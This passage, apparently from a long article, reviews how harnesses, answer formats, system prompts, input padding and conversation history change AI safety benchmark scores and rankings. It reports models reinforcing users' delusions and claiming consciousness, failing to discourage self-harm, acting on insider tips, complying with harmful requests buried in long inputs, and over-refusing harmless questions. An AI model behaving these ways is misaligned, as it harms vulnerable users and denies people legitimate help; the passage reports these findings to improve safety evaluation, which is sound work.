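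A similar bug appeared when Gringras tried three commercial harnesses. If a response had no clearly marked answer, the software looked for a capital letter standing alone, so it took the "I" in "I can determine that" as the model's choice. This penalized the harness that produced long answers and caused most of a 48-point gap between two of the harnesses. The gap fell to 15 points after he fixed the bug. In the same tests, his software failed to send the answer options for BBQ, so no model ever chose "unknown" and bias appeared to increase dramatically. He found both errors by reading the prompts and responses, since the scores alone looked believable.

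### A harness that lost the options

The main study, which led Gringras to the format problem, was about harnesses. It put 2,617 questions to the five models above and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions came from BBQ, TruthfulQA, the sycophancy set, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench that checks whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Only this last benchmark uses open-ended answers.

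Each model answered every question in four ways. It answered directly, or through one of three harnesses:

- a reasoning loop, in which the model could think in steps and use a calculator, a notepad and a search of the prompt
- a critic, in which a second call to the same model reviewed the answer and the model could revise it once
- question splitting, in which the model divided the question into parts, answered each part in a separate call and then combined the results (programmers call this map-reduce)

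Direct answers were safe 75.9% of the time, averaged over the four benchmarks. The rate was 75.1% with the reasoning loop, 75.0% with the critic, and 68.6% with question splitting. The rate with question splitting was 7.3 points lower than with direct answers, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The question-splitting harness usually changed the format of multiple-choice questions by dropping the answer options. Gringras followed 150 questions through the harness and recorded what the model received in each call. Of those questions, 75 originally had lettered options, but only eight of the 423 calls that answered the individual parts contained any trace of options. For a BBQ question that offers "Robert", "Margaret" and "Not answerable", the model might write one task to find relevant information in the passage and another to answer the question, without copying the three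 choices into either. The final scores didn't show this change, so a reader could easily conclude that splitting up a question weakens a model's safety training.

To see how much this mattered, he built a version that added the options to every part, with a note to consider them. Five models answered 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA in this way. The share of the loss that the options restored is

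recovery = (safe with options restored − safe with splitting) / (safe when direct − safe with splitting)

| | Direct | Splitting | Splitting, options restored | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

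Restoring the options reversed most of the decline in performance for three models and none of it for Llama 4. The ranking of the models also changed. For example, Mistral did better than Llama 4 when tested directly, worse with splitting, and better again once the options were restored.

The number of calls doesn't seem to be the cause, because in the format experiment the harness that repeated the whole question scored 772 out of 1,100 with options, the same as direct answers.

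The March version went further and treated the harness problem and the format problem as one, but they can't be entirely the same because their effects often point in opposite directions. TruthfulQA scores rose by 5.7 points when the models answered open questions, but fell by 19.3 with question splitting. BBQ scores also rose in the open format and fell with splitting. A likely reason is that the harness mixed the formats. The model worked out its partial answers without the options, but the final call still had to match them to a letter. The revised paper calls a shared cause only a hypothesis, and no longer divides the 7.3 points between format and real changes in safety. The results don't allow that division, because the restored options came with an extra instruction and the test covered only two benchmarks.

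The benchmark result may exaggerate the harm to users of a company's products that run on a question-splitting harness if those users type open questions, which have no lettered options for the harness to drop.

### Opposite effects on two models

The average fall was 7.3 points, but results differed greatly between models. With question splitting, DeepSeek fell 15.1 points and Opus 15.5, while Llama 4 rose 0.9. DeepSeek was safer than Llama 4 when the models answered directly (70.2% to 67.0%), but Llama 4 was safer by about 13 points with splitting. Opus stayed ahead of Llama 4, but its lead shrank from 18 points to about 2.

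The effects differed most on sycophancy. The table gives the share of the 500 questions on which each model did not side with the user:

| | Direct | Reasoning loop | Critic | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
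| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

With question splitting, Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. The average over the five models changed by only 0.4 points, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have thought the harness was harmless.

This rank reversal is also firmer than the one in the format experiment. Opus leads GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points when both models answer directly, slightly more than the margin of error, and trails it by 13.6 points with question splitting, well beyond the margin. If an evaluator tested Opus through the question-splitting harness and GPT-5.2 directly, GPT-5.2 would appear to be ahead by 10 points.

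Gringras looked for an explanation in the parts that the models wrote for themselves, which sometimes repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus repeated these details on half of the questions. It resisted agreeing 18.7% of the time when it repeated them and 46.0% of the time when it left them out. Llama 4 repeated them on about a quarter of the questions, and its corresponding rates were 12.4% and 35.8%. Copying the user's views into every part may make a model more likely to agree with them. But the models may also have repeated those views on the questions where they were most likely to agree anyway, so the figures don't establish a cause.

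### Responses from the wrong model

The October revision removed 2,696 of the original 62,808 responses, leaving 60,112. The most serious error was that Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced all 2,000 of the sycophancy responses recorded under Gemini 3 Pro's name. In March, those responses had made Gemini 3 Pro appear to be the most sycophantic model, resisting the user only 6.0% of the time. Gringras excluded them, so the study now has no sycophancy result for Gemini 3 Pro. He also excluded 66 responses from GPT-5.2 because the stored prompt belonged to a different question. The other 630 removed responses were empty or could not be scored.

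The exclusion makes Gemini hard to rank. Its average for direct answers is now 89.6%, the highest of the six models and above Opus at 85.2%. Although both averages come from the same study, Gemini's leaves out sycophancy, the benchmark on which every model does worst. Without sycophancy, Opus would average about 94%.

Other results changed as well:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses analyzed | 62,808 | 60,112 |
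| Effect of question splitting on the average score | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |
| Effect of question splitting on sycophancy resistance | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| Gap between open and multiple-choice BBQ | 16.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Reliability coefficient | 0.000 | 0.251 |

The BBQ gap shrank because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%, while the open score stayed at 99.2%. The main finding about question splitting still held, as did the opposite effects on Opus and Llama 4.

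The ranking also calls for caution because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, which then had the highest average in every configuration among the five models with sycophancy results. He gave all the models the same prompts and scoring rules and published the code, but small choices during development could still have favored Opus. Without Opus, question splitting still has an effect of 5.6 points, but leaving Opus out doesn't test whether its top rank is deserved.

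### An overall safety score

The reliability coefficient in the table addresses a broader question, which is whether these models have a stable order at all once their scores are averaged. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners want to know if a student's mark reflects ability or a lucky choice of questions. Here the models take the place of students, and the benchmarks and harnesses take the place of exam questions:

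reliability = stable differences / (stable differences + differences that depend on the benchmarks and harnesses chosen)

Both quantities are variances. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the models' average scores would keep the same relative positions with any similar selection of benchmarks and harnesses, while a coefficient of 0 would mean that the average could not be used to predict which model would do better on another selection.

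Gringras estimated that about a quarter (0.251) of the variation in average scores among the five models with complete data reflects lasting differences between them. A model's stable score typically differs from the overall mean by about 2.6 points, while the choice of benchmarks and harnesses typically shifts its average score by about 4.5 points. Most of this instability comes from the benchmarks, because a model that does well on one often does less well on another.

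The estimate is extremely uncertain, mainly because it is based on only five models. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be anything from useless to good. The estimate also depends on which data are included. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, but is 0.37 with all the benchmarks and the available Gemini data.

The revised figures don't support Gringras's conclusion from March, when the coefficient was 0.000, that the models' rankings reversed completely from one benchmark to another. They do mean that nobody should choose between these models by their average score on these four benchmarks. He estimates that a similar study with twelve benchmarks and eight harnesses would reach about 0.51, which is still modest. The coefficient applies to the average score, so it doesn't show that a ranking on BBQ alone would be unreliable.

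### Instructions the reader doesn't see

The wording of instructions can matter even when the question, the options and the number of calls stay the same. In another experiment, Gringras had the six models review their answers to 300 BBQ questions. The instructions ranged from a simple request to pass the answer along to a forceful demand to check it for bias.

The forceful instructions lowered every model's accuracy, but by very different amounts. Opus fell from 96.3% to 94.0% and Mistral from 88.7% to 66.7%. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 scored almost the same under the neutral instructions, at 92.7% and 92.0%. Under the forceful ones, GPT-5.2 dropped to 79.7% and Llama 4 only to 87.7%, which put Llama 4 ahead by 8 points.

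In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras describes this as making bias worse. That is misleading, because the models had shifted toward answering "cannot be determined" even where the passage contained the answer. BBQ also counts this excessive caution as an error. Whether GPT-5.2 was really less safe than Llama 4 under these instructions depends on whether excessive caution counts as unsafe.

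Instructions like these usually sit in the system prompt, which also affects how readily models refuse. The benchmark and the harness may both need to put text there, as Gringras's study shows. He placed each benchmark's instructions in the system prompt, as planned, but his harnesses then added their own text in some calls and replaced the benchmark's instructions in others. Comparing two harnesses therefore also means comparing two sets of system prompts.

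The instructions can even disable the harness. Gringras considered testing another harness, the Recursive Language Model, which lets a model work through a long input by writing code. With a benchmark's restrictive system prompt, GPT-5.2 stopped using the harness's functions in all ten cases he tried. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have attributed them to the model working with the harness, when in effect it had worked without it.

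### Rephrased and published prompts

These experiments changed the format or the surrounding instructions. Rewording the request itself has given less clear results. A small project in 2026 rephrased seven prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy in up to 26 ways each, from typing errors to changes of tone. It tested 14 models, running each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

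Rewording prompts had few consistent effects. The same change often made one model look worse and another look better, or affected one test but not another. More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to rewording, and changes of tone did not reliably have larger effects than typing errors. The clearest consistent effect came from presenting the request as hypothetical, which made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones, though that trend depended heavily on a few older Llama models.

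For nearly all the models, sycophancy scores varied more between prompts than between repeats of the same prompt, so the wording probably had some effect. But the project used only two or three original prompts per test, too few to show how often rewording would change which model looks safer. The results are a reason to test with several wordings, but they can't be used to correct a score obtained with one.

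Another problem is that newer models may have been trained on a prompt that has been public for years. In a well-known test by Scheurer and colleagues, a model acts as a stock trader under pressure and receives an illegal insider tip. Researchers later wrote 200 new versions of the prompt with the same meaning, some shorter and some longer, and ran each one 100 times on models from several companies.

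Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade on the tip in every run, on every version of the prompt. Llama 3.3 traded on it in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt, but in only about 1% with much shorter versions. An evaluator would therefore report a gap of more than 85 percentage points using the published prompt and almost none using a short one. Sonnet never looks less safe than Llama, but a third model that traded on the tip in 20% of runs on every version would look much safer than Llama on the published prompt and much less safe on the short ones.

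The researchers suspect that the published prompt had entered the training data and taught some models the bad behavior it describes. This would be surprising, since a developer who trains a model on a public test would normally teach it to pass. The evidence is indirect. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 also broke the rule more often on new versions about as long as the original than on shorter ones, and they could not have memorized the new versions word for word. The shorter versions may leave out some of the pressure on the trader. For Llama 2, the published prompt did not stand out from others of similar length, and violations became more common as the prompts grew longer.

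## Input length

Longer versions of the insider-trading prompt may also have put more pressure on the model, so they can't isolate the effect of length. A cleaner test keeps the request the same and adds other text around it, called padding. If a model refuses a request on its own but complies when the same words appear inside a long document, its score on short prompts is a poor guide to how it behaves with long documents.

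Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on the same harmful requests at different input lengths, as the control for a study of a more elaborate attack. They placed each of 100 requests, word for word, at a random point in the text of an unrelated book and ended with a neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure. Without the book, every model scored 100% safe. The average was 96% with 16,000 tokens of text and 95% with 64,000, so the padding had little effect on most models. But Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% and then 55%, while GPT-5.2 and two Claude models stayed at 100%. A comparison using only the short prompts would have missed the 45-point difference between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2.

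The judge counted a response as unsafe only if it fully achieved the harmful goal, so a model that failed to find the request in the book also counted as safe. This may have made some models look safer than they were. In a matching test with harmless requests, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 95% without padding to 75% at 64,000 tokens. Missed requests can't explain Gemini 3 Flash's decline in safety, since a model has to find a request before it can fulfill it.

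### Padding an agent's task

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues tested agents instead in *When Refusals Fail* (2025). They used the easiest version of the AgentHarm tasks, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to use, so that models would not fail because the tasks were too difficult. They recorded how often each model refused and gave it a harm score based on how much of the harmful task it completed. They also ran harmless tasks.

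The padding ran to 200,000 tokens, and to 800,000 for GPT-4.1-nano. In the main experiment it consisted of random tokens after the task description:

| | Listed input limit | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | rose from about 5% to about 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | fell from about 80% | fell to zero |
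| DeepSeek V3.1 | 128,000 | dipped, then jumped near the limit | fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stayed very high | not tested beyond 10,000 tokens |

As inputs grew longer, the refusal rates of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast moved in opposite directions, so no single correction for length could work for both. The change was also uneven, since GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000.

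It is unclear how far Grok's refusal rate fell. The abstract gives the rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10%, but the results section says it halved, which would make it about 40%. Without padding, Grok refused more often than GPT-4.1-nano. At 200,000 tokens, it would refuse much less often than GPT-4.1-nano if the 10% figure is right, but about as often if the rate is 40%. The evidence therefore supports the fall in Grok's refusal rate well, but not a reversal in the order of the two models.

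The paper also discusses DeepSeek's results at 200,000 tokens, well above the model's listed limit of 128,000. According to the appendix, the researchers stopped testing each model at its limit and converted the random padding into DeepSeek's own tokens. This conversion is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because DeepSeek would have had to represent the same text in 36% fewer tokens, and random pieces drawn from another company's vocabulary would probably need more. The result is best read as DeepSeek's behavior near its limit, although the exact limit is unclear. GPT-5 could not handle 200,000 tokens despite its listed limit of 400,000, so the researchers stopped at 150,000.

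Other conditions also differed between the models. GPT-4o judged GPT-5's refusals using stricter instructions, while GPT-4.1-nano judged those of the other three models, including its own. The researchers reached most of the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers, and could not rule out filters there. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether they reached GPT-5 that way. These differences make the gaps between models less reliable than the changes within each model.

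Hadeliya and colleagues then compared four kinds of padding:

- random tokens
- passages of fiction
- articles and textbook passages related to the category of harm
- descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them

GPT-4.1-nano completed more harmful work when the padding was fiction than with any other kind, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. It would therefore have looked safer in a test padded with random tokens than in one padded with fiction. Grok's harm score did not follow this order. It stayed near its unpadded level at first, and the results for all four kinds of padding converged between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

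Both models' performance declined more slowly when the random padding came before the task than when it came after. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models follow a task description more easily when it is close to the point where they start working. An evaluator who puts a document before the request for one model and after it for another therefore creates a confound, even if both inputs contain the same words.

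### Less harm from a failing model

GPT-4.1-nano's harm score fell to about a third of its original level at 200,000 tokens of padding. Read alone, that looks like a large gain in safety. But the model also did half as well on harmless tasks, and a rough calculation shows how much that contributed:

harmful work completed ≈ share of tasks not refused × ability to complete tasks

without padding: 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

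with 200,000 tokens: 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

The second figure is 32% of the first, close to the observed fall. Changing only the refusals would have given 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, and changing only the ability would have given 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. Loss of ability therefore seems to have reduced the harm more than the extra refusals did. The calculation is approximate, partly because a model that refuses midway still gets credit for the steps it completed.

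Grok is a more extreme case. At 200,000 tokens it refused less often than with shorter inputs, which suggests it was less safe, but it could not complete even the harmless tasks, so it could do little harm. Readers cannot infer from its refusal rate or its harm score how a more capable version would behave at that length.

Evaluators can detect this problem by adding harmless requests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tested disguised requests rather than long ones, four models scored within 0.08 of one another on harmful requests, but their scores on harmless requests covered two thirds of the possible range.

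The rise in refusals may be a kind of failure. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them, and a later experiment makes this more plausible. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave five models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of facts about a fictional universe, then asked questions that contained a false statement about it. The right response was to correct the statement. The questions were harmless, yet all five models declined to answer much more often as the input neared their limits. They rarely accepted the false statement at any input length.

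Questions drawn from a longer text might be harder. To check this, Eliav took 20 questions from the shortest text and asked the same ones with every longer text. Refusals still rose. A safety test that counted every refusal as a success could have scored this rise as an improvement.

### Fixed lengths and fixed shares

Giving every model the same number of tokens seems fair, but 128,000 tokens nearly fill one model's input and take up a small part of another's. These are the shares of Eliav's harmless questions that three of the models declined to answer:

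| Tokens of text | Claude Haiku 4.5 (limit 200,000) | Claude Sonnet 5 (limit 1 million) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (limit 1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | 15.4% | 0.4% |
| 64,000 | 70.4% | 31.7% | 0.4% |
| 128,000 | 89.6% | 21.7% | 4.2% |
| 256,000 | – | 57.9% | 35.0% |
| 512,000 | – | 78.8% | 25.0% |

At 128,000 tokens, Haiku declined 68 points more often than Sonnet. But that text used 64% of Haiku's limit and only 13% of Sonnet's. At 512,000 tokens, about half its limit, Sonnet declined 78.8% of the questions, within 11 points of Haiku's rate at 128,000. Most of the difference between the two Claude models at a fixed length therefore disappears when each is tested at a roughly similar share of its limit. (The shares are approximate because Eliav estimated the token counts, and the true counts could be up to 1.6 times as high.)

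The limit doesn't explain everything. Gemini has the same limit as Sonnet but declined only 25.0% of the questions at 512,000 tokens. Models also differ greatly in how much of their stated limit they can use, so testing them all at the same share of it wouldn't make conditions equal. In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), a small Qwen model performed steadily until the input reached 40% of its limit, then lost nearly half its score by 50%. Grok 4 Fast broke down between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, or 2.5% to 5% of its listed limit. GPT-4.1-nano had lost half its performance on harmless tasks at 20%.

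Testing at fixed lengths also excludes models that can't take inputs that long. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 downloadable models with 32,000 tokens of documents. Only 26 could take 128,000 tokens, and only 11 could take 200,000. GLM 4.5, which invented the fewest answers at 32,000 tokens, was not among the 11. Averaging all the models at each length would therefore mix the effect of length with the loss of some of the best models.

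Even models that can take the same lengths may change places. Roig asked about things that did not appear in the documents and recorded how often each model made up an answer. With each model at its best temperature setting, the rates for two versions of GLM were:

| Tokens of documents | GLM 4.6 | GLM 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| 128,000 | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| 200,000 | 69.5% | 46.7% |

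GLM 4.6 was more reliable with the shortest documents and less reliable at the other two lengths. The ranking clearly reversed under a shared setup, with at least eight runs per setting. But the test measured invented answers, and a model's tendency to make things up may not predict how it responds to harmful requests.

Equal token counts may not mean equal amounts of text, because each developer uses its own tokenizer to divide text into tokens. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, compared ten tokenizers and found that the number of characters per token differed by about 20% to 50% on most kinds of text, and by 100% for emojis and strings of digits. Hadeliya and colleagues built their random padding with an OpenAI tokenizer and gave the same text to Grok, whose token count may have been quite different.

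For someone choosing a model to read a particular set of documents, the fairest comparison gives each model the same text, even if it fills more of one model's input limit than another's. A model that fails because the text nearly fills its limit is still unsuitable for that user's task. Tests that fill the same share of each model's limit are more useful for finding out why two models differ, and whether the difference would remain if both had room to spare.

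### Documents about the harmful subject

People usually include a document because it has something to do with their request. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, tested this on 16 models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their 1,543 cases each paired a risky instruction with web documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words. Every model had a lower safety rate with the documents than with the instruction alone, and several changed places:

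| | Instruction alone | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.3% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 25.9% |

The two columns use different scoring rules, which exaggerates the decline. For the first column, Lu and colleagues tested the instruction alone and counted a case as safe if that one response was safe. For the second, they tested each case with the instruction before the documents and again with it after them, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe. A model that was equally safe in all three tests could therefore score lower in the second column.

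The stricter scoring rule can't explain all of Llama 3.1 8B's drop in safety. If only 13.4% of cases were safe in both positions, the average safety rate over the two positions was at most (100 + 13.4) / 2 = 56.7%, at least 17.5 points below the model's rate for the instruction alone. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 70B gives a maximum of 63.0%, higher than its original 55.6%, so its apparent decline could come entirely from the scoring. The rank reversals are also uncertain, since the stricter rule favors models that respond consistently.

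A separate experiment gives better evidence about relevance. Lu and colleagues tested four models on 400 instructions with random words, documents on other subjects, the original documents or no added text, keeping the three kinds of text equal in length. All four models were least safe with the original documents, but the kind of text made relatively little difference to the two Llama models and more to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

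The researchers varied the input length, adding the most relevant paragraphs first. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the input grew, while the two GPT models became much less safe within the first 500 words and then changed little. A test that used only random padding could therefore have made the GPT models look safer with long inputs than they would be with documents about the harmful subject.

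### From padding to real use

Padding a harmful request with harmless text makes the input longer and also makes the request a smaller part of it. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters, separates these effects with a second test that fills the whole input with copies of the unsafe text. If a filter misses a request surrounded by harmless text but catches it when it is repeated to the same length, dilution is more likely than length to be the cause. Hadeliya and colleagues had no such control, so their results can't show whether their models reacted to the length itself.

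Their main results also come from an unusual input, a task followed by 200,000 random tokens. Padding before the task did less damage, and it is closer to the input of an agent that has built up a long record of work. The researchers note that real inputs may consist of code or tool output, which they did not test.

Padding can also change the effect of other parts of the configuration. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a protective system prompt helped a model resist attacks when the input was short. When the input had long padding, the model did worse with the prompt than without it. A developer who tests a safety instruction only on short requests may be relying on protection that disappears in long sessions.

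Some systems compress the text into a shorter internal representation before passing it to the model. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that this made models refuse fewer harmful requests, by amounts that varied between models, while they still answered almost all the safe ones. A padding test on the uncompressed model would not detect this drop in refusals.

Padding differs from a real conversation mainly in that it contains no exchange between the user and the model. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026), seven models completed 20 ordinary tasks before receiving an AgentHarm request. Safety rose by about 23 points on average, even though the input was much longer.

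## Conversation history and information about the user

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the earlier messages were ordinary tasks unrelated to the harmful request. In real conversations, earlier messages usually lead up to the latest one. The user may have mentioned an illness or a plan, and the model may follow or correct the example set by its own earlier replies. If an evaluator gives one model a long history and another a single message, the inputs differ in length, in what they reveal about the user and in what they show of the model's earlier behavior.

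Much of the evidence comes from research on delusions, because reported cases of chatbots reinforcing someone's delusions often involve hundreds or thousands of messages.

### Adding earlier messages

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built *DelusionEval* from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They cut the logs into 589 histories of up to 20 messages and replayed them to 16 models. At each user message, the tested model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. The researchers scored the reply but never added it to the history, so every model read the same text.

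GPT-5.1 judged the replies for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm. This method agreed with human labels a little under 80% of the time.

In a further experiment, the researchers added more of the original conversation before the 20 messages. The message the model had to answer and the messages just before it stayed the same. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

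Some histories can't be extended to the required length because they already begin near the start of the conversation. If only 100 earlier messages exist, a request for 350 adds only 100, so the average for "350 messages" would mix long histories with short ones. Moore and colleagues therefore kept only the cases with exactly the required number of earlier messages.

This makes the lengths accurate but changes which cases are in the test. The 30.0% appears to cover all the self-harm cases, while the 41.1% covers only those from deep inside a long conversation, when the user may be in a worse state. There were few cases to begin with, and they came from only six people. The researchers used the same cases at every length when they plotted delusional behavior and how often models discouraged violence, but they did not do this for self-harm. Part of the 11-point rise could therefore come from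 harder cases.

A longer history also contains more bad replies from the original chatbot, which the tested model might copy. To separate this from the number of messages, the researchers fitted an equation:

chance of a behavior = a + b × (extra messages / 100) + c × (share of earlier replies with that behavior / 10%)

b is the effect of 100 extra messages when the share of earlier replies with the behavior stays the same. It was about 6 points for expressions of friendship or romance, about 4 points for delusional behavior and about −4 points for discouraging harm. For sycophancy and for helping the user do harm, it was indistinguishable from zero. At −4 points per 100 messages, 350 messages would reduce the discouraging of harm by about 14 points, roughly in line with the 11 points for self-harm. Copying bad replies is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the extra messages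 also give the model more information about the user, so b doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

The experiment seems to have covered only GPT-5.4, so it does not show a change in the models' ranking. All the charts of longer histories are for that model, and the 30.0% matches its result in the main test. The study's cost records list 28 runs of GPT-5.4 in its default setting and one run of every other configuration. Those 28 runs account for more than half of the total cost of about $3,500, so repeating the experiment on every model would have been expensive.

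The results do show how unequal histories could mislead. These are the shares of replies that failed to discourage self-harm:

| | Extra messages | Failed to discourage self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | none | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 350 | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | none | 36.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | none | 70.0% |

With equal histories, GPT-5.4 does better than the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano by 6.6 points. If an evaluator gave the extra messages only to GPT-5.4, Nano would look better by 4.5 points. GPT-5.4 would still lead the two Claude models and GPT-4o under the same mismatch.

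### One history, five models

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, varied the conversation history for several models. In a conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant on the ChatGPT website, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user who comes to believe the world is a computer simulation. By the end of the conversation's 116 turns (about 30,000 tokens), the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed it was becoming conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality.

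The researchers gave five models either the whole conversation, only its first 50 turns, or no history, followed by one of 12 test prompts. In one prompt, Lee asks for support in stopping his psychiatric medication. Human raters, who did not know which model had written a reply, scored it from 0 to 3 on several behaviors. The risk score averages four of them: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it, and making misleading claims about AI.

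| Risk score | No history | 50 turns | 116 turns | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.33 | 0.04 | about 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | – | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.12 | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.90 | about 1.70 | 2.08 | 1.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.65 | – | – | 1.91 |

The safety score, where higher is better, averages four protective behaviors: challenging the delusion, showing concern, referring Lee to other people for help, and calming things down.

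| Safety score | No history | 50 turns | 116 turns | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 1.71 | 2.71 | about 2.57 | 2.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.47 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | – | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | – | – | 0.33 |

Nicholls and colleagues give the missing values only in a chart. The values marked "about" are calculated from the overall averages, which add up only if the 116-turn column includes three extra prompts given only at that level. One of these hints at suicide, so that column is a slightly harder test than the others. The study's significance tests use only the 12 shared prompts.

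Conversation history significantly raised the risk scores of GPT-4o and Gemini and the safety scores of Claude and GPT-5.2. Grok's risk scores also rose, but the increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

The models' ranking hardly changed with conversation history. GPT-5.2 and Claude were clearly safer overall than the other three. GPT-4o's risk score was slightly lower than Gemini's with no history and slightly higher after 116 turns, and GPT-5.2 moved ahead of Claude on safety by about 0.1. Neither pair differed significantly overall, so these swaps could easily be due to chance.

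The gaps between risk scores changed a great deal, however. GPT-4o's score exceeded GPT-5.2's by 0.44 with no history and by about 2.1 after 116 turns. An evaluator who tested only opening messages would have found the right order but missed most of the difference. Unequal histories could also have produced the wrong order. Grok with no history scored 1.65, lower than GPT-4o's 2.12 with the full history, although Grok was by far the riskier model when neither had a history.

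The replies suggest why the effects went in opposite directions. In one prompt, Lee claims that the model is transmitting thoughts into his mind. Gemini denied this when it had no history and confirmed it when it had the full conversation. In another prompt, he asks for experiments to test the simulation theory. GPT-5.2 rejected the theory but suggested some experiments when it saw only that message. After 50 turns, it refused and pointed out that his beliefs were becoming fixed. The history gave both models more evidence that Lee was unwell, but also more examples of a chatbot playing along.

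The study used one history about one delusion, and each model answered each prompt only once. As a check, the researchers generated five more replies to one prompt from Claude and five to another from Grok. All five of Claude's replies took the same position, and so did four of Grok's. The researchers note that the history changed in content as well as length, and that an equally long but ordinary conversation would be unlikely to do the same harm.

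### Separating delusion from distress

Users with delusions are often also distressed, and either the delusions or the distress could affect how a model responds. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) separated the two by running two versions of each simulated conversation. In both, the user became more distressed over 16 turns and spoke of self-harm, suicide or harming others in the last four. In one version, the user also held a delusion, such as a belief in a spiritual mission. A Qwen model played the user, and six other models were the chatbots.

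The researchers recorded whether each reply directed the user to professional or social support. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B did this more often when the user was delusional. OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.1 8B did it less often. For two of the models, these are the shares of conversations with at least one such reply in the last four turns:

| | Distress only | Distress and delusion |
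|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 66% | 22% |
| Qwen3 30B | 37% | 11% |

OLMo stays ahead of Qwen, but its lead shrinks from 29 points to 11. When one model intervenes more with delusional users and another intervenes less, the gap between them must change by more than either model's own shift, so a test without delusional users could give a very inaccurate measure of that gap.

Averaged over the six models, delusion multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.62 when distress was mild. In the last phase, when the danger was greatest, this effect was multiplied by 0.39, which gives 1.62 × 0.39 = 0.63. Delusion thus lowered the average odds by about 37% in that phase, but the average doesn't show that three of the six models intervened more.

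The models that failed had usually recognized the user's distress. When Aquilina and colleagues asked the six chatbots to assess the user before replying, the chatbots identified at least moderate distress in 88% to 99% of the final turns with delusion and in 94% to 100% of those without. The six would therefore have scored similarly on a test of whether a model can recognize a user in trouble.

Models also differed widely in how often they confirmed the user's delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude did so in fewer than 5% of turns, Llama 3.3 70B in 41%, and the other three in 53% to 61%. All six scored below 6% when the user was not delusional, as expected, since there was no delusion to confirm.

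### Replayed and live conversations

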